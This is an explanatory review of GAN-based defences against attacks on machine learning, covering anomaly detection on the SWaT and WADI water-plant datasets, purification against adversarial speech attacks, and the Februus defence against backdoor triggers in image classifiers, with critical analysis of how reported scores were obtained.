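SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working treatment plant built for security research. Its dataset contains readings from 51 sensors and actuators, taken every second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for the first seven days, and experimenters launched 36 attacks over the last four. In one attack, they changed the reported level of a tank from 800 to 200 millimetres, which made the controller stop a pump and reduced the plant's output.

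Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, trained a GAN on the normal days. Both of its networks are LSTMs, which process a sequence step by step and retain information from earlier steps. The GAN models two-minute windows of 12 steps each. To save computation, Li and colleagues first reduced the 51 readings to five with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of readings that vary most.

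Like AnoGAN, the detector searches for the closest match G(z*) to each new window x, but its score uses the discriminator's final output instead of inner features:

λ · Σ|x − G(z*)| + (1 − λ) · D(x)

where λ balances the two terms. As printed, they work against each other, because an attack should raise the error but lower D(x). The program presumably handles the sign differently. The system only raises an alarm for operators to investigate and doesn't clean the readings.

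The detector caught 63.6% of the abnormal readings, and 93.3% of its alarms were correct. With one principal component instead of five, it caught only 7.2%. It did poorly on single sensors. Li and colleagues were encouraged by accuracies of 81% and 88% on a pump and a valve that are either on or off, but about 87% of the readings were normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have done about as well. On the valve, the GAN caught 3% of the abnormal readings.

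The same team extended the method a year later in *MAD-GAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) and also tested it on WADI, a water-distribution network with 103 recorded variables and 15 attacks. The best F1 scores were 0.77 on SWaT and 0.37 on WADI. The team describes the SWaT result as nearly 100% precision and recall, but no single setting achieved both. One setting had 99.99% precision but caught only 55% of the abnormal readings. Another caught 99.98% of them, but only 12.2% of its alarms were correct. Since 12% of the test readings were abnormal, that setting flagged almost everything.

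The best scores also come from selected settings. Li and colleagues tried ten window lengths, and recall swung widely from one round of training to the next. With short windows, F1 on SWaT was mostly between 0.22 and 0.24. An operator would have to choose the settings without knowing which ones will work best on future attacks.

### Simple detectors do as well

Li and colleagues compared their GAN with a weak version of PCA. PCA can detect anomalies on its own by projecting each reading onto a surface fitted to the normal data and measuring the reading's distance from that surface. This works like projecting onto a generator's range, except that PCA's surface is flat and its projection is exact. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set up PCA more carefully and got much better results. The table gives each detector's F1 score at its most favourable threshold.

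| Detector | Tested by | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD-GAN | Li and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Autoencoder | Li and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| PCA | Li and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| PCA | Sarfraz and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| USAD, adversarially trained autoencoders | Sarfraz and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Length of the vector of readings | Sarfraz and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.28 |
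| Random guessing | Sarfraz and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The two teams prepared the data differently, so small differences between their results mean little. Even so, a GAN is hard to justify on SWaT when the magnitude of the vector of readings, which requires no training, scores about the same. Sarfraz and colleagues also replaced several deep detectors with linear models trained to imitate them, and the scores barely changed. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.92 on SWaT for each of PCA, an autoencoder and a convolutional network.

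A scoring rule called point adjustment greatly inflates some published scores. If a detector flags a single moment of an attack, the rule counts the whole attack as detected. Under this rule, random guessing gets an F1 of 0.96 on SWaT, above every real detector Sarfraz and colleagues tested. *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection via Dynamic Graph Forecasting* (2023) lists MAD-GAN at 0.87 on SWaT and 0.71 on WADI, far above its inventors' own figures, and point adjustment is a likely reason. Sarfraz and colleagues think researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark because it is flawed and unreliable.

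A GAN can also fail completely on this data. Sarkar, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Can Tree Based Approaches Surpass Deep Learning in Anomaly Detection?*, tested a GAN, though not MAD-GAN, on six datasets from SWaT. Its discriminator gave every reading the same score, so it flagged all of them. Across all the paper's datasets, the GAN's results had a standard deviation of up to 0.577 over three runs, which is what results of 0, 0 and 1 would give. The highest for an autoencoder was 0.199.

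The recurrent MAD-GAN did no better than the older EGBAD at detecting network intrusions either, with an F1 of 0.90 on KDD99 compared with EGBAD's 0.94.

### Speech

An attacker can add faint noise to a recording so that a speech-to-text system transcribes it as a phrase the attacker chose. *Class-Conditional Defense GAN Against End-to-End Speech Attacks* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2020) adapts Defense-GAN to remove this noise. The program converts the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time, and searches for the closest spectrogram the generator can produce. It then turns that spectrogram back into sound for the speech-to-text system. Spectrograms don't contain the phase, which is the timing of each wave, so the program reuses the phase of the incoming recording, including anything the attacker hid in it.

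The search compares spectrograms by their eigenvalues, numbers that summarise a matrix, instead of by squared differences. For two eigenvalues a and b, the chordal distance is

|a − b| / (√(1 + a²) · √(1 + b²))

The distance between 1 and 2 is about 0.32, but between 101 and 102 it is about 0.0001, so small relative changes in large eigenvalues have little effect on the measure. Eigenvalues alone can't identify a spectrogram, because swapping its time and frequency axes leaves them unchanged. The method therefore also requires the ordinary distance to be small.

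The table shows word error rates after three attacks. The error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. DeepSpeech and Lingvo are speech-to-text systems.

| Attack | System | GAN with autoencoder | Audio compression | Class-conditional Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | DeepSpeech | 24.0% | 17.4% | 5.4% |
| Genetic algorithm (black-box) | DeepSpeech | 18.5% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
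| Attack designed to survive room acoustics | Lingvo | 21.2% | 19.3% | 7.3% |

The new defence recovered between 67% and 78% of the sentences without any error, though simple compression did slightly better against the genetic algorithm attack. All three attacks targeted only the speech-to-text system. Esmaeilpour and colleagues also tried BPDA, an attack that takes the defence into account, and found it effective. To get back to about the same error rates, the defence needed 2.4 times as many search steps for DeepSpeech and 3.1 times as many for Lingvo. Adding steps may not be a lasting solution, because on images a long search eventually reproduces the perturbation.

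Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, assumed from the start that the attacker knows the defence. Their system identifies which of 40 people is speaking, and they tested it on 1,283 recordings. Defense-GAN had to reconstruct each recording in blocks of 80 frames, which was slow, and it smoothed away so much detail that accuracy on clean speech fell. They therefore mixed the reconstruction x* with the original x:

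α · x* + (1 − α) · x

This brings back some of the lost detail, but also a share 1 − α of whatever the attacker added to the spectrogram.

Joshi and colleagues got better results by using a GAN differently. They used one trained as a vocoder, a program that produces a waveform from a spectrogram. It needs only one pass, with no search for a latent code. They combined it with randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the input of a classifier trained to tolerate such noise. The combination raised average accuracy under attack to 93%, from 52% without a defence.

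An attacker can compute the vocoder's gradient exactly, unlike Defense-GAN's, and Joshi and colleagues tested attacks that use it. That makes their result more credible than most. But their Carlini–Wagner attack took only ten steps in its inner loop, while standard attacks on images have used up to 10,000, so a longer attack might be more effective.

### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a classifier during training. For example, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a flower sticker to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The finished classifier works normally except on images with the sticker, which is called the trigger. Anyone who downloads a trained model or pays another company to train one is at risk.

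*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the trigger from each image at run time. It first uses Grad-CAM to map which parts of the image contributed most to the classifier's output. A trigger has to dominate the output to work, so it usually shows up strongly on the map. Februus covers the most influential region with a grey box, and a GAN fills in the box to match the rest of the picture. The classifier then labels the repaired image.

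The generator learns to fill in grey boxes placed randomly on ordinary unlabelled images. One discriminator evaluates the whole image, and another evaluates only the filled-in region. Filling in the region is necessary because leaving it covered can reduce accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

Doan and colleagues tested the defence on small photographs, two sets of traffic sign images, and a set of face images, with triggers such as a sticky note or a facial tattoo. The defence reduced the rate at which triggers produced the attacker's label from 100% to at most 0.25%. Accuracy on images without a trigger fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. The largest drop was on traffic signs, probably because the most influential part of a clean image is often the sign itself.

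This use of a GAN avoids a weakness of Defense-GAN, which fits its output to every pixel of the input, including those the attacker changed. Februus's generator isn't given the pixels under the box, so if the box covers the trigger, the attacker has no influence over what replaces it. The defence depends on the box being in the right place. It leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so it isn't designed to stop a faint perturbation spread over the whole picture.

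Februus did less well against a trigger that works only on certain people's faces. The attack's success rate fell from 98% to 15%, and Doan and colleagues say reducing it further would lower accuracy. They added the triggers to the images digitally, so the tests don't show how well the system works on a real sticker filmed by a moving camera.

### What changes outside images

Many readings are discrete. A valve is open or closed, and a network connection uses one protocol or another. A generator that produces continuous numbers can output 0.4 for a valve, which adds to the reconstruction error even when nothing is wrong. The gradient search has a similar problem because it works by making small changes, which discrete values don't allow.

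There is also no natural distance between two states of a plant, because its sensors measure in different units. In the tank attack, the reported level changed by 600 millimetres, while the normal flow at the affected point was about 1.2 in its own units. If a detector added up the differences, the level would count for hundreds of times more than the flow. Developers have to rescale the readings or the errors, and their choice affects the result. In Sarfraz and colleagues' tests, different ways of rescaling the errors moved PCA's F1 from 0.76 to 0.83 on SWaT and from 0.51 to 0.65 on a version of WADI.

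The attacker's limits are different too. A small perturbation budget makes sense for a photograph because people shouldn't notice the change. In a plant, an attacker may control only a few sensors but be able to change their readings a lot, and the false readings have to be physically plausible. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which attackers fooled recurrent detectors by changing only some of the readings. The attacks in SWaT and WADI targeted the plant and were not designed to deceive a detector, so MAD-GAN's results don't show how well it would detect an attacker who knows it is there.

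Normal behaviour also changes over time. SWaT took five to six hours to settle after startup, and Li and colleagues left those hours out of the training data. A detector trained this way could flag every restart as an attack. Over months, wear, repairs and changes in demand can also cause false alarms, so the operator has to retrain the GAN on recent data.

Retraining can make a detector vulnerable, because undetected attacks can end up in the data labelled as normal. Ozbek and colleagues simulated this on SWaT by adding attack readings equal to 1–10% of the normal training set. Detectors based on distances to nearby data points were affected most, PCA was fairly stable, and two kinds of autoencoder were in between. They didn't test a GAN.

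### Toolkits, guidance and use in practice

Developers can try GAN purification with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that IBM started. It includes two preprocessors, DefenseGAN and InverseGAN. Both search for a latent code before classification, and InverseGAN can start from an encoder's estimate. Users have to supply their own trained generator. The library also contains attacks, which Joshi and colleagues used to test their defences in a setup from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

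Official guidance gives limited support to purifying inputs with a GAN. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, lists input restoration as a countermeasure, described in general terms as processing inputs to undo adversarial perturbations. The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, doesn't include GAN purification among the three main kinds of defence against altered inputs that have held up, which are adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification (proving mathematically that small changes to an input can't alter the answer).

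None of the studies of water plants, speech or backdoors documents a GAN in production use. SWaT and WADI are real physical systems, but Li and colleagues analysed data that had already been collected from them. Companies may use such detectors without publishing their work, and a method's inclusion in a toolkit shows only that it is available.

Habib and colleagues describe a design for a future self-driving system in which a monitor would compare incoming sensor data with the training data while the car is driving. If the data looked unfamiliar, the car would switch to a safer, more limited mode and record the scene for its developers. They tried GANomaly as the detector, but it did badly on recorded street scenes.
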